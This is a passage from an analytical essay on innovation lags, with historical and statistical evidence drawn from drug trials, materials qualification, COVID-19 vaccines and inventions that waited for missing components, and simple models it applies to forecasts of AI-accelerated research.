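The medians for the two stages add up to 36 years, but the median total is 32. This is because a median is the middle value in a sorted list, and each column has a different technology in the middle. Nuclear power is in the middle for the first stage, while the compact fluorescent lamp, which had a very short first stage and a long second one, is in the middle for the total. No technology on the list took 18 years for each stage. Means do add up, apart from rounding, so they are safer for forecasting stage by stage.

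The rows for combined-cycle gas and the LED lamp need qualification. Britain's first commercial combined-cycle gas plant opened in 1990, after a European restriction on burning gas for electricity that had been in place since 1975. The published medians can be reproduced only by counting those 15 years in the second stage. Starting the second stage when the plant opened would split the 46 years into 41 and five, and lower the second-stage median from 18 years to 16. The LED lamp's 24 years is a minimum, because the lamp had not reached widespread use when the data ended in 2016.

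Electricity generation took longest, with a median of 43 years, compared with 27 for the nine consumer and end-use products. Gross and colleagues couldn't identify a clear reason, but power stations last for decades, so utilities rarely replace them. Generating technologies also need time to grow into large units. Among the consumer products, those that replaced something similar had a median of 27 years, compared with 35.5 for new kinds of product. But only four products were new kinds, and two of them, the cash card and the video recorder, were as quick as most of the replacements.

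The car's 46-year lag after market introduction is partly due to how long its market kept growing. Americans had 258 million household vehicles in 2014, the highest number up to then, and the number first passed a fifth of that in 1954. Population growth and rising incomes contributed to the growth, as did improvements to the car.

### The formative phase

Bento and Wilson (2016), in *Measuring the duration of formative phases for energy technologies*, studied the "formative phase", when a technology is on sale but not yet established. They define it as beginning with the first repeated, rather than one-off, commercial production and ending when 2.5% of potential users have adopted the technology. Across 16 energy technologies, the phase lasted 22 years on average, ranging from four years for fluid catalytic cracking to 85 for the stationary steam engine. Without the steam engine, the average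 is about 18 years.

This phase can overlap both stages in the previous table. For Danish wind power, it ran from 1977 to 1992, starting two years before Gross and colleagues' date for market introduction and ending five years before widespread use. For the car, it ran from 1888, when Benz was already producing cars for sale, to 1911. Gross and colleagues dated the car's market introduction to the Ford Model T of 1908, so some people were already buying cars during most of its 23 "pre-market" years.

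Bento and Wilson tested ten explanations for why some formative phases were longer, each time comparing the averages of two groups. Technologies that could readily replace an existing one averaged 17 years, while those that needed new infrastructure or habits averaged 31. But the second group includes the steam engine, and the other five technologies in it averaged only about 20. Environmental technologies such as wind power and electric bicycles averaged 24 years, against 15 for a comparison group. The initial cost and the size and lifetime of each unit made no clear difference. Energy supply technologies averaged 25 years and end-use technologies 20, but that gap could easily be due to chance.

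With so few cases, Bento and Wilson accepted any difference that had less than a one-in-five probability of arising by chance. Ten tests at that standard would produce two false findings on average. Some results were also the opposite of what they expected. For example, technologies whose units grew much larger had shorter formative phases. Bento and Wilson partly attributed this to two technologies in this group, nuclear power and fluid catalytic cracking, whose early development they linked to wartime acceleration.

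### What does speeding up one stage achieve?

If the first stage takes a years and the second takes b, making the first stage k times faster gives:

new total = a/k + b

If the work before market introduction went ten times faster, the car would take about 48 years (23/10 + 46) instead of 69, and the LCD television 15.5 instead of 20. The median for all 13 technologies would fall from 32 years to about 20. Even if this first stage took no time, the car would still need 46 years and the LCD television 15.

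The video recorder's total would fall much further, from 27 years to ten, because 19 of those years were spent getting it to market. Speeding up the second stage instead would cut the car's total to about 28 years and the LCD television's to 6.5. So anyone forecasting that AI will speed up its own research has to specify which stages get faster.

These sums assume that people spent the first stage on work they could have done faster. Bell Laboratories had a solar module working outdoors within a year of making the silicon cell, so faster laboratory work would not have removed most of the 37 years before commercial supply to the German grid. A missing component or the wait for test results delayed other inventions for years. But faster research might also shorten the second stage if it led to a cheaper or better product. Falling prices, for example, helped flat-screen televisions spread.

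### How money buys time

*Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) describes several ways a company can spend more to finish a project sooner. It can put more people on the project, though each added person helps less than the last. It can start a step before the previous one has produced all its results. Or it can try several approaches at once, in case the preferred one fails.

In 1961, the economist Richard Nelson used an imaginary fighter aircraft to calculate the value of pursuing several approaches in parallel. Each prototype costs $10 million, takes 20 months, and has a 40% chance of revealing a good design. A good design needs another 20 months and $50 million to finish, while a poor one needs another 50 months and $100 million. With two prototypes, the chance of at least one good design is 1 − 0.6², or 64%, so the expected time is 20 + 0.64 × 20 + 0.36 × 50, or 50.8 months.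 Scherer added the option of building prototypes one after another and stopping at the first good one.

| Plan | Expected cost ($ million) | Expected time (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Up to three prototypes, one after another | 80.4 | 65.7 |
| One prototype | 90.0 | 58.0 |
| Two at once | 88.0 | 50.8 |
| Three at once | 90.8 | 46.5 |
| Five at once | 103.9 | 42.3 |

Building two prototypes at once is faster and cheaper than building one. Beyond two, saving more time is expensive. Going from three prototypes to five costs another $13 million and saves about four months. The total time can't fall below 40 months with any number of prototypes, because even a good design needs 20 months of prototype work and 20 more to finish.

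A company that is already efficient usually has to pay for extra speed, though a badly run one may be able to save both time and money. General Bernard Schriever, who ran the US Air Force's ballistic missile programme, insisted that there was no trade-off between speed and cost, because the quickest approach was also the cheapest. Overheads do add up for as long as a project runs. The Japanese car projects also seem to support Schriever, since they were faster than the American and European ones and used only a third as many of the car makers' own engineering hours, although suppliers did more of the work. But this comparison is between different organisations, so it doesn't show that a given company could cut its costs by speeding up.

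Civilian firms also have to choose between finishing sooner and spending less. In *The Time-Cost Trade-Off Function, Overlapping Stages, and the Timing Decision* (1971), Mansfield, Rapoport and colleagues studied how cost varied with time for 29 product innovations, and compared the projects' actual durations with those that would have maximised expected profit. The fastest possible schedule isn't necessarily the most profitable, because saving the last few months may cost more than the earlier sales bring in.

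For *Industrial Innovation in Japan and the United States*, Mansfield (1988) asked 50 Japanese and 75 American firms how long they took from the start of applied research to the first commercial introduction. The American firms took 18% longer by the Japanese firms' estimates and 6% longer by their own. In a second sample, of 60 firms, the difference came from products that used technology from outside the firm. Japanese firms took about 25% less time on these products than on products that used their own technology. American firms also finished development sooner when they used outside technology, but they then took at least as long to bring the product to market, so the total hardly changed.

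Mansfield also broke down what 100 firms had spent on new products introduced in 1985. Applied research accounted for 18% of the cost in the United States and 14% in Japan. Equipping factories and starting production accounted for 40% and 54% in the two countries. A cheap stage can still be slow, but these shares suggest that research was a fairly small part of the effort needed to launch a product.

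After launch, progress depends partly on how much customers are willing to invest. Mansfield found that Japanese firms often bought industrial robots with an expected return of 20%, while American firms frequently required at least 30%. In 1985 the Japanese firms had four to eight times as many robots per employee. Mansfield estimated that applying the American standard would have cut Japanese robot use by half or more.

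### The atomic bomb and civilian nuclear power

The atomic bomb is the most famous case of spending more money to save time. The US government initially backed five ways of producing the uranium or plutonium, each expected in May 1942 to cost about $100 million. Scherer recounts that four of the five went into production. The ranking of the methods changed several times between 1940 and 1943, so backing only one would have been risky. The centrifuge was one of the leading candidates in December 1941, but officials cancelled its production plant less than a year later. The government also developed two bomb designs at the same time, and used both in August 1945.

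Klein wrote that, in terms of Bright's stages, the government took over after stage 2 and pursued several approaches on a massive scale through stages 4, 5 and 6. Civilian nuclear power benefited from that work but still took more than 20 years to get from stage 2 to stage 7.

The bomb had one customer, who needed only a few and cared far more about speed than price, whereas power companies needed reactors that could run for decades and earn back their cost. The wartime effort seems to have shortened nuclear power's early development, since Bento and Wilson put its formative phase at 13 years, well below the average of 22 for the technologies they studied. But in France nuclear power took 21 years to go from market introduction to widespread use, slightly longer than wind power in Denmark or solar power in Germany.

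## Why do drugs and materials take so long?

Makers of drugs and aircraft parts need most of their evidence before the first sale, because a product that fails in use may kill someone. They can't sell a clumsy first version and improve it later, as Haloid could with its first copier in 1949. Some of the evidence also takes years to appear, however many people work on it.

### From target to approval

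Drug development usually starts with a target, a molecule in the body or in a microbe that a drug could act on to treat a disease. Chemists look for a compound that affects the target and test it in cells and animals. There is little data on how long this preclinical work takes. Kimmitt and Vieira (2020) note that most studies of drug timelines focus on the later stage, when companies test drugs in people.

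Those tests have three phases, and a regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then reviews the results. Chancellor (2024), in *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling*, calculated how many drugs pass each step, using 10,954 programmes from 2014 to 2023, each of which tested one drug for one disease. The durations below come from an earlier edition of the same analysis, which the data company Citeline and the trade association BIO published in 2021.

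| Stage | Main question | Mean years | Share that pass | Left of 1,000 programmes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | Is it safe, and at what dose? | 2.3 | 47% | 473 |
| Phase II | Does it seem to work? | 3.6 | 28% | 132 |
| Phase III | Does it work in a large trial? | 3.3 | 55% | 73 |
| Regulator's review | Do the benefits justify the risks? | 1.3 | 92% | 67 |

The four durations add up to 10.5 years, and more recent figures are similar. The median time in clinical development was 9.7 years in 2023, 8.9 in 2024 and 10 in 2025. These medians come from *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026), an article in Applied Clinical Trials by an executive of IQVIA, a company that runs trials for drug makers.

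Unlike the lists of famous inventions, these records include failures, so they can be used to calculate the share of projects that never succeed, which is missing from Enos's list. About 93% of drug programmes that enter Phase I are never approved. The chance of approval rises from 7% on entering Phase I to 14% on entering Phase II and 50% on entering Phase III. A forecaster who knows how many years a drug has been in development, but not which stage it has reached, therefore lacks most of the useful information.

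### Biology, recruitment and review

Many trials can't end until enough participants have fallen ill, relapsed or died for researchers to compare the treatments. If the yearly risk is constant and low, the wait is roughly:

years = events needed / (participants × yearly risk)

Suppose a vaccine trial needs 150 infections, and 1% of participants catch the disease each year. With 30,000 volunteers the trial takes six months, but with 1,000 it takes 15 years. When the outcome is rare, a company can therefore shorten the trial by enrolling more participants, if it can find and pay for them.

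They help less when the outcome comes late. In early HER2-positive breast cancer, it takes about 13 years for 20% of patients to die, but only about six for 20% to die or have a recurrence. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* uses these figures to show that a trial could finish in half the time by counting recurrences as well as deaths. This is safe only if treatments that prevent recurrence also prolong life, as they mostly do in this disease. Across eight trials with more than 21,000 patients, a treatment's effect on recurrence or death accounted for about 85% of the variation in its effect on survival, after the analysts left out one outlying trial. For a new disease or an unfamiliar kind of drug, researchers must first run the long trials to find out whether the shortcut works.

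Companies can also avoid the wait by choosing shorter projects. *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) found that private investment in cancer research is skewed away from long projects. Trials are shorter for late-stage cancer than for early-stage cancer or prevention. The average development time therefore probably understates how long the preventive drugs that companies didn't pursue would have taken.

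Recruitment depends more on organisation. The median time to enrol a trial's patients rose from 14.9 months in 2024 to 16.3 in 2025, which IQVIA's *Therapeutic areas driving clinical trial growth* (2026) attributes largely to the number of cancer trials. At that speed, three consecutive trials would spend about four years recruiting, although doctors can treat and follow the first patients while they look for the rest. The gaps between trials also grew by three months in 2025, according to the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026*. The article in Applied Clinical Trials attributes such gaps to late decisions and to staff and plans that aren't ready, which have little to do with biology.

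The regulator's review is the shortest of the three. *The answer is 17 years, what is the question* (Morris, Wooding and Grant, 2011) lists a 2003 study in which US drugs took 6 years from the first clinical test to the application, and 7.5 years from that test to approval. The review took about a year and a half, or a fifth of the total. Without it, a ten-year programme would still take more than eight years.

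But the regulator also decides what evidence the trials must produce, and that can matter much more. *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application* (Hanney, Wooding and colleagues, 2020) describes a study in which HIV drugs had the shortest Phase III and overall times, because the FDA let companies apply for approval before they had completed large trials. Patients facing a fatal disease had demanded a different balance of risk and benefit.

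### The decades before the trials

Human trials come late in a drug's history. In *Timelines of translational science* (2017), McNamee, Walsh and Ledley counted the scientific papers about the targets of 138 drugs that the FDA approved between 2010 and 2014. For 102 of the drugs, the count followed an S-curve, with rapid exponential growth and then a slowdown. From the start of the rapid growth, the median time was 25 years to the slowdown, 28 to the first clinical trial and 36 to approval.

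No drug in the sample won approval before research on its target had begun to slow. Drugs that entered trials before that point spent an average of 11.5 years in them, compared with 8.5 for those that entered later. This suggests that better knowledge of the target shortens trials. The sample can't show how often early attempts fail, because it includes only approved drugs.

As with the ferrites in TRACES, no one was trying to make the product for most of those 36 years. In an earlier study, Eder and colleagues counted from the papers that identified the target or the first promising compound, and found a median of 22 years to approval. For the drugs in both studies, McNamee and colleagues started counting 12 years earlier on average, which accounts for most of the difference.

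Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues (2008) measured the lag to a different end event, a paper with 1,000 or more citations claiming that a treatment was effective. They took treatments with at least one such paper from 1990 to 2004 and looked for the first paper or patent describing how to make or isolate each one. The median lag was 24 years, and the middle half of the cases ranged from 14 to 44 years, according to the passages quoted in Science-Based Medicine's *The life cycle of translational research*.

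Some of the longest lags belonged to treatments that didn't work as well as claimed. Where later studies contradicted the influential paper or found a smaller benefit, the median lag was 44 years, compared with 17 for claims that held up. Vitamin E, for example, had been available for decades before researchers claimed in the 1990s that it greatly improved survival. So the 24-year figure partly reflects mistaken claims made about old substances, and 17 years is the better figure for treatments that work.

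Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues also recalled that of 101 very promising discoveries published in major basic science journals between 1979 and 1983, only five had led to a licensed treatment by 2003, and only one of those was in wide use.

### Where does the 17-year figure come from?

Doctors and officials often repeat that research takes 17 years to reach patients. Morris and colleagues reviewed 23 studies of lags in health research and found that the 17-year estimates measured different things.

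Balas and Boren got their 17 years by adding up durations from separate studies of the steps between original research and use in practice. One of these steps took 6 to 13 years, so the total could be from 17 to 23. Grant and colleagues traced five advances in the care of newborn babies through four generations of papers, each citing the one before. The spans ranged from 13 to 21 years, and three of the five were 17. In a book by Wratschko, the time from discovering a drug to selling it was typically 12 years and at most 17.

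Morris and colleagues wondered whether the estimates agreed by coincidence. They suggested that old records and memories run out at about the same point, which would limit every estimate to a similar length. Only one of the studies they found followed research all the way into practice. Still, the assumed lag affects the estimated return on research. A British study that assumed a 17-year lag estimated that the health gains from heart research gave an annual return of 9%. The return would have been 13% with a lag of ten years and 6% with a lag of 25.

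### Pesticides and crops

Other products that need a regulator's approval also have long lags. Pesticides that the US Environmental Protection Agency registered in 1974–75 had been discovered an average of 97 months earlier, according to an industry study that Klein cites. The last 42 of those months ran from the first application for an experimental registration to full registration, but not all of that time was paperwork, because companies were still testing. The "two-year" feeding studies alone took two and a half to three years to prepare and carry out.

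DDT went from invention to innovation in only three years, before the modern rules existed. But that is one famous success, and silicones, also on Klein's list, took 39 years.

WIPO reports that genetically modified crops now take about 16.5 years to get from discovery to approval, and that developers must adapt them to local soils, climates and pests. Farmers can then adopt them quickly. Modified cotton took about ten years to reach 80% of the cotton area in the United States and five years in South Africa. WIPO partly credits simpler approval procedures for South Africa's speed.

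### Why new materials take one to two decades

A new class of materials takes about 10 to 20 years to go from initial research to first use, according to the 2011 White House paper that launched the Materials Genome Initiative. Much of the work comes after researchers have found a promising material. Factories make tonnes of it, where a laboratory makes a few grams or kilograms, and the larger batches heat and cool differently. The result may be weaker or less uniform than the laboratory sample, so engineers have to change the recipe or the process and test the material again.

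They also need to know how weak the worst pieces will be. For a critical aircraft part, designers use a strength that at least 99% of pieces exceed, and they want 95% confidence in that number. The simplest method is to break *n* pieces and use the strength of the weakest. That strength is too high if every piece happens to come from the strongest 99%, which has a probability of 0.99ⁿ. Getting that below 5% requires 299 pieces. Fewer will do if the strengths follow a known statistical distribution, but the pieces have to come from several production batches, which have to be made first.

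Other tests measure how a material ages. A machine that loads and unloads a piece of metal 20 times a second needs six days for ten million cycles, but 19 months for a billion. Turbine blades also creep, meaning that they slowly stretch under load at high temperature. A blade that must last 100,000 hours would need more than 11 years of testing under normal conditions, so engineers run hotter tests and extrapolate. A common rule, the Larson–Miller relation, treats this quantity as constant for a given load:

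temperature in kelvin × (20 + log₁₀ of hours to failure)

For an alloy that lasts 100,000 hours at 1,100 K, the Larson-Miller parameter is 1,100 × (20 + log₁₀ 100,000), or 27,500. At 1,150 K the same alloy would fail after about 8,200 hours, so an extra 50 degrees cuts its life from about 11 years to 11 months. The rule can give the wrong answer if the heat changes the metal's internal structure in a way that normal use would not, so engineers still want some long tests.

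A new material can need years of work after it is designed. The American company QuesTek used computer models to choose the composition of Ferrium S53, a steel for aircraft landing gear meant to resist corrosion without a coating of toxic cadmium. Design work began around 2000, and the steel first flew on a US Air Force trainer in December 2010. Even with the computer models, it took about a decade to make the steel at full scale, establish its minimum strength and qualify the part.

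The Materials Genome Initiative set out to make this process at least twice as fast at a fraction of the cost, by combining computer models, experiments and shared data. It has helped to build large public databases of calculated properties, which let researchers discard poor candidates without making them. It is hard to tell whether the initiative has halved the lag, because materials first studied in 2011 have had only 15 years to reach the market, and any that need 20 are not yet counted. The databases are also more useful for choosing a material than for predicting how it will behave when a factory makes it in repeated batches.

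### How COVID-19 vaccines took less than a year

COVID-19 vaccines are the best evidence that a regulated product can move much faster. They took an average of seven months from the start of trials to emergency authorisation, according to FDAnews (2021), compared with a median of nine years and four months for vaccines approved in the previous five years. Emergency authorisation requires less evidence than full approval, but the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine got full US approval in August 2021, only about 16 months after its first trial began.

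Measuring vaccine development from January 2020, when Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, leaves out some work that was already done. Hanney and colleagues, writing that June, describe how teams at the company Inovio and at Oxford's Jenner Institute had been developing a vaccine against MERS, a related virus. They had vaccine platforms, reusable designs they could adapt to a new virus. An international coalition founded in 2017 had also been funding work on an unknown future "Disease X".

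Developers then overlapped stages that normally follow one another. Inovio continued its animal studies while it ran its Phase I trial, and other teams planned Phase II before Phase I ended. Manufacturers prepared to produce vaccines that might not work, and regulators prepared to act quickly on the results. Public and charitable money covered much of the financial risk. The main trials still enrolled tens of thousands of people, but in a pandemic enough of them caught the disease within months to show whether the vaccines worked.

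So a good part of the usual nine years is financial caution and waiting in queues, which governments can reduce if they are willing to pay. Doing this for every drug at once would be hard. Hanney and colleagues point out that lockdowns had stopped much other research, so COVID-19 work had few rivals for resources in the short term. Urgency also can't make up for missing knowledge. Researchers have been looking for an HIV vaccine since the 1980s, and there is still no licensed one.

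### What has AI changed so far?

Drug companies mostly use AI to find molecules, so its first effects should appear early in development. *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) reports that AI-enabled programmes at small companies had a Phase I success rate of 75% over the latest three years, well above the rate for other programmes at similar companies. The Phase II rate was about the same for both groups, and too few drugs had finished Phase III to compare.

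*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computer methods for designing cancer drugs, describes a similar pattern in another small sample, with success rates of 80% to 90% in Phase I and about 40% in Phase II. According to the review, AI can help in Phase I because that phase mostly tests whether the molecule is safe and behaves as expected in the body. Phase II tests whether acting on the target helps patients, and AI has not yet improved the odds of that.

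If Phase I success rose from 47% to 75% and the later rates in Chancellor's data stayed the same, the overall chance of approval would rise from 6.7% to 10.6%. Companies would need to start nine or ten programmes for each approved drug, down from 15. That would be a large saving, though the drugs that succeed would take just as long. The gain may be smaller than this, because a high pass rate can reflect an easier test as well as better molecules. Chancellor reports that more than 75% of drugs passed Phase I in 2006–08, and that the rate later fell below 40% partly because companies began using this phase to weed out drugs that didn't seem to work.

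None of this had shortened development across the industry by 2025, when the median time returned to its 2022 peak of ten years. If preclinical work takes five years of a 15-year total, making it ten times faster would cut the total to ten and a half years. AI could save more by helping scientists understand targets sooner, since that was the longest stage in McNamee and colleagues' data, or by shortening recruitment and the gaps between trials.

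With materials, too, the best-known AI results come from the discovery stage. In 2023 Google DeepMind announced that its GNoME model had predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures, of which about 380,000 looked stable enough to be worth trying to make. The same year, an automated laboratory in Berkeley, California, reported making 41 new compounds in 17 days, but chemists who re-examined its data in 2024 concluded that none of them was new. Even a new material found that quickly would still have to go through scale-up, strength tests and ageing tests before anyone could build an aircraft with it.

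## Why do some inventions wait decades for a missing component?

Some of the longest lags in the historical lists include decades when hardly anyone worked on the invention, because it needed an enabling component that nobody could make yet. An enabling component is a part, material or supporting technology without which an invention cannot work or sell. Waiting for the component can take far longer than finishing the product once the component is available.

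Battelle compared the slowest and fastest of the nine innovations it studied, the heart pacemaker (1928 to 1960) and the videotape recorder (1950 to 1956). Klein reports that Battelle found several reasons for the pacemaker's 32-year lag, including social taboos, opposition from doctors and the Second World War, but thought the most serious obstacle was "probably" the lack of suitable electronics and materials. The videotape recorder needed only existing technology.

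### The pacemaker and the videotape recorder

A pacemaker consists of a pulse generator and a lead, the insulated wire that carries the pulses to the heart. Battelle's start date probably refers to Mark Lidwill, an Australian doctor who revived a stillborn baby with electric pulses in 1928. A few years later, Albert Hyman of New York built a hand-cranked machine with a spring motor. It delivered current through a needle in the chest. *Early History of Cardiac Pacing and Defibrillation* (Furman, 2002) reports that the medical profession did not accept the machine and that critics objected that it interfered with natural events. Paul Zoll's machine of 1952 worked through the closed chest and ran on mains electricity. It typically needed about 100 volts, which was so painful that patients had to be sedated, and no reported use on a patient lasted longer than 11 days.

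A permanent pacemaker had to fit inside the body and run on batteries. According to Invention & Technology's *Many Paths To The Pacemaker*, the one that the engineer Wilson Greatbatch built with the surgeon William Chardack used two junction transistors, a type Bell Laboratories first announced in 1951, and ten mercury cells of a kind invented in 1947 for army walkie-talkies. Epoxy resin and silicone rubber kept out body fluids.

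The lead, the wire that carries current to the heart, was the last part of the implantable pacemaker to be ready. In 1957, surgeons in Minnesota began sewing a steel wire into the heart wall, which meant that less than five volts was needed. But scar tissue formed around the tip, and the wire sometimes broke because each heartbeat bent it, 86,400 times a day. Chardack and Greatbatch tried several designs of their own before adopting a plug-like lead from Medtronic, then a small company. Chardack first used it in a patient in September 1959. In June 1960 he implanted a complete pacemaker in a retired factory inspector, who lived another two and a half years.

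Low demand also played a part. Most of the heart specialists whom Chardack and Greatbatch consulted thought that heart block, the condition a pacemaker treats, was rare. According to *History of cardiac pacemaker therapy in Germany*, a Swedish company never applied for a patent on its device, which a surgeon had implanted in 1958, because the market looked poor. But that device had failed within a day. Chardack suspected that doctors rarely diagnosed heart block because they had no effective treatment for it, so the missing parts may have been one reason for the low demand.

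The videotape recorder's lag was short partly because Battelle started counting after the crucial component, magnetic tape, was available. A television signal carries far more information than sound, too much for the steel wire used in early sound recorders. Invention & Technology's *The Race To Video* recounts that the German company BASF developed a plastic tape coated with iron oxide in 1935, but the war kept it from American engineers. At the end of the war, an American officer, Jack Mullin, found a tape recorder in a Frankfurt radio studio. He posted two of the machines home in pieces and demonstrated tape recording in San Francisco in 1946. If Battelle had found a 1930 proposal to record television on tape, it would have reported a lag of 26 years instead of six.

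The engineers still had problems to solve after 1950. With a fixed recording head, the tape had to run at 300 inches per second or more. The Californian company Ampex mounted the heads on a spinning drum instead, and its team began full-time work in January 1952. Its early machine used two-inch audiotape from 3M, as a team member recalls in ETHW's *My Ten Years at Ampex and the Development of the Video Recorder*. Ampex suspended the project for over a year but still had a product in 1956. Its engineers could design a new drum in a few weeks, whereas Hyman could not have made a transistor.

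### Two lamps and a display

In the early 1920s, General Electric and Westinghouse experimented with lamps that pass a current through sodium vapour. These lamps are very efficient, but hot sodium attacks ordinary glass. The economist Arthur Bright (1949) reports in *The Electric-Lamp Industry* that the lack of a resistant glass stopped them from developing a commercial lamp. German glassmakers developed a resistant glass around 1931. The Dutch company Philips announced its sodium lamp in 1932, and cities in several countries soon installed them as street lights. A lack of demand can't explain the delay, because companies had already tried to make the lamp and sold it as soon as they had the glass.

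The fluorescent lamp, with its 79-year lag, is a less straightforward case. Edmond Becquerel made the first one in 1859 by putting luminescent solids in a glass tube and passing a current through the thin gas inside. It gave little light and soon failed. Few people had a use for it anyway, because the first public power stations for lighting were still two decades away. When they came, Edison's light bulb drew attention away from other kinds of lamp.

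Arthur Bright identifies the main missing part as a discharge tube that would run safely and easily on the ordinary 120-volt supply. Three engineers in Berlin made the first suitable one in 1926, and a year later Albert Hull of General Electric found a way to make such tubes efficient and long-lasting. The components were then available, but the large American lamp makers were not looking hard for new light sources, which Bright attributes to their vested interest in ordinary bulbs. According to DeLair, in *Engineering Forum*, the physicist Arthur Compton wrote to General Electric in 1934 about an experimental fluorescent lamp he had seen in England. The company then developed its own and began selling it in 1938. Of the 79 years, 67 passed before the last component was made, about eight were neglect, and about four were development.

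Liquid crystal displays had a shorter wait, and the people who wanted the missing material paid for the search. A liquid crystal flows like a liquid, but an electric field can turn its molecules, changing how much light passes through. The early materials worked only when hot. In 1967 the American company RCA made mixtures that worked at room temperature, and it showed its displays in 1968, but these compounds deteriorated in use. With support from a British defence laboratory, George Gray's group at the University of Hull made a new family of liquid crystals in 1972. Physics Today's *George William Gray* describes them as the first that were stable, colourless and suitable for the "twisted nematic" design, which became standard in watches and calculators. A timeline in Display Daily (2023) puts their commercial production in 1974, when another company was already selling less stable mixtures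 for such displays. Manufacturers therefore needed the new material to make a durable product, but not to make the first sale.

### Was a component really missing?

People sometimes blame a missing component for failures that had other causes. Charles Babbage's first mechanical calculator failed largely because of its cost, a dispute with his engineer and the loss of government money. Many people assumed that nineteenth-century workshops could not make the parts for his machines precisely enough, but in 1991 the Science Museum in London completed a working calculator from his plans of the 1840s, using parts no more precise than those workshops could have made. A Swedish father and son, Georg and Edvard Scheutz, sold a similar machine in the 1850s.

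By Enos's dates, the gyro-compass took 56 years to get from Léon Foucault's gyroscope of 1852 to the first commercial instrument in 1908. Foucault set his gyroscope spinning by hand, and it slowed down within about ten minutes. Inventors had gyroscopes with electric motors by the late 1870s, so the lack of a motor doesn't explain the remaining 30 years. A magnetic compass works well enough on a wooden ship but badly inside a steel hull, so demand for the gyro-compass came mainly from later warships and submarines. Hermann Anschütz-Kaempfe developed his because he wanted to take a submarine under the Arctic ice.

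| Invention and start date | Last enabling component | Years until it arrived | Years from then to first sale or use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluorescent lamp, 1859 | Low-voltage discharge tube, 1926 | 67 | 12 |
| Heart pacemaker, 1928 | Durable lead, 1959 | 31 | 1 |
| Gyro-compass, 1852 | Electric drive, late 1870s | About 25 | About 30 |
| Sodium lamp, early 1920s | Resistant glass, about 1931 | About 10 | 1 |
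| Stable liquid crystal display, 1968 | New liquid crystals, 1972 | 4 | 2 |
| Videotape recorder, 1950 | None | 0 | 6 |

The last stage was short when someone was already trying to make the product before the component arrived. It was long for the gyro-compass, which had few potential customers, and for the fluorescent lamp, which the leading manufacturers had little reason to want.

### A model of waiting for the last part

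Suppose an invention needs n parts that don't exist yet, and each will arrive at a random moment within the next 40 years. The invention has to wait for the last of them. The chance that a particular part arrives within t years is t/40, so the chance that all n do is (t/40)ⁿ. On average, n random moments divide the 40 years into n + 1 equal gaps, and the last part arrives at the end of the nth gap:

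expected wait = 40n / (n + 1)

| Missing parts | Expected wait in years | Chance that all arrive within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 50% |
| 2 | 26.7 | 25% |
| 3 | 30 | 12.5% |
| 9 | 36 | 0.2% |

If one of the nine parts were available from the start, the expected wait would fall only from 36 years to 35.6. Most progress on components therefore brings the product little closer, until the last one suddenly makes it possible. Sharpe, Cosh and Connell, in *Funding Breakthrough Technology*, describe a similar pattern in seven technologies, including liquid crystal displays, optical fibres and inkjet printing. Progress was slow until a breakthrough and then rapid, though all seven were successes.

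The model assumes that every part eventually arrives, that nothing can substitute for it, and that finishing the product afterwards takes no time. It also assumes that the parts arrive independently, which is doubtful because several of the pacemaker's parts came out of the same boom in military electronics. If three parts always arrived together, the expected wait would be 20 years instead of 30. Inventors can also sometimes pay for the search for a part rather than leave its arrival to chance, as the British defence laboratory did for liquid crystals.

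With a fixed number of parts, the model can't produce waits as long as some in the historical data. When several parts are missing, most waits are close to 40 years and none are longer, but the gyro-compass took 56 years and the fluorescent lamp took 79. This limit disappears if each missing part has the same chance of arriving every year, however long people have already waited. If each part takes 20 years on average, the expected wait for all n parts is 20 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n), or about 37 years for three parts and 57 for nine.

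The long tail comes from mixing inventions that lack parts with inventions that don't. Suppose every invention takes seven years of work, and one in five must first wait for three parts, which takes 30 years on average under the original 40-year assumption. The median lag is seven years, because most inventions wait for nothing. The mean is 7 + 0.2 × 30, or 13 years, and about 19% take more than twenty years. Enos's list of 35 products has similar figures, with a median of eight years, a mean of 13.6 years and 17% over twenty years. The inputs were chosen to give a close match, so the match doesn't confirm the model, but it shows that a few long waits are enough to produce this pattern.

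### Inventions that seem to have come late

Some inventions catch on long after all their parts are available. People had wheels and suitcases for generations before wheeled luggage became a commercial success. Bernard Sadow, an American luggage executive, thought of combining them in 1970, but earlier inventors had already patented luggage with wheels. One explanation for the delay is that porters carried the bags of people who could afford to travel, and few passengers had to walk through large airports. Another is prejudice. Sadow later recalled that department stores turned him down because they thought men would refuse to wheel a bag.

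Missing components account for part of the bicycle's delay, but not all of it. Carpenters could have built Karl von Drais's wooden running machine of 1817 centuries earlier, but nobody had much reason to expect that a rider could balance on two wheels in a line. Pedals followed only in the 1860s. The modern bicycle, with a chain and two wheels of similar size, dates from 1885 and depended on light steel tubes, wire spokes, ball bearings and accurate chains. Some of these had existed in some form long before, but not at a quality and price that would make a bicycle worth buying. A forecaster should therefore date a component from when it became good and cheap enough, which may be decades after its invention.

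Even specialists can overlook a component they already have. An Italian inventor patented a rotating head for audio recording in 1938, and RCA also held a patent on rotary-head recording. But RCA's engineers scaled up a conventional audio recorder instead, running tape at 30 feet per second, as TV Technology's *The Videotape Recorder Turns 50* recounts. Ampex used the rotating head and built a practical videotape recorder first. One could treat recognising the right combination as another missing component in the model, but nobody can list it in advance.

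### What a forecaster gains from knowing the parts

The average lag in the mixed example above is 13 years, which is a poor forecast for either kind of invention. An invention with nothing missing should take seven years to become a product, while one missing three parts should take 37. According to a table in *How Is Science Done?*, doctors were using X-rays about a month after their discovery in late 1895. Many laboratories already had the necessary tubes and photographic plates, so an average over past medical inventions would have been useless as a forecast.

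Knowing how many parts are still missing also helps partway through the wait. If t years have passed and k parts are still missing, the expected remaining wait in the 40-year model is:

remaining wait = (40 − t) × k / (k + 1)

After 20 years, the remaining wait is ten years if one part is still missing and 15 if three are, regardless of how many parts were needed originally. The stronger form of the third premise in the argument for long AI timelines is that at least one part is still missing.

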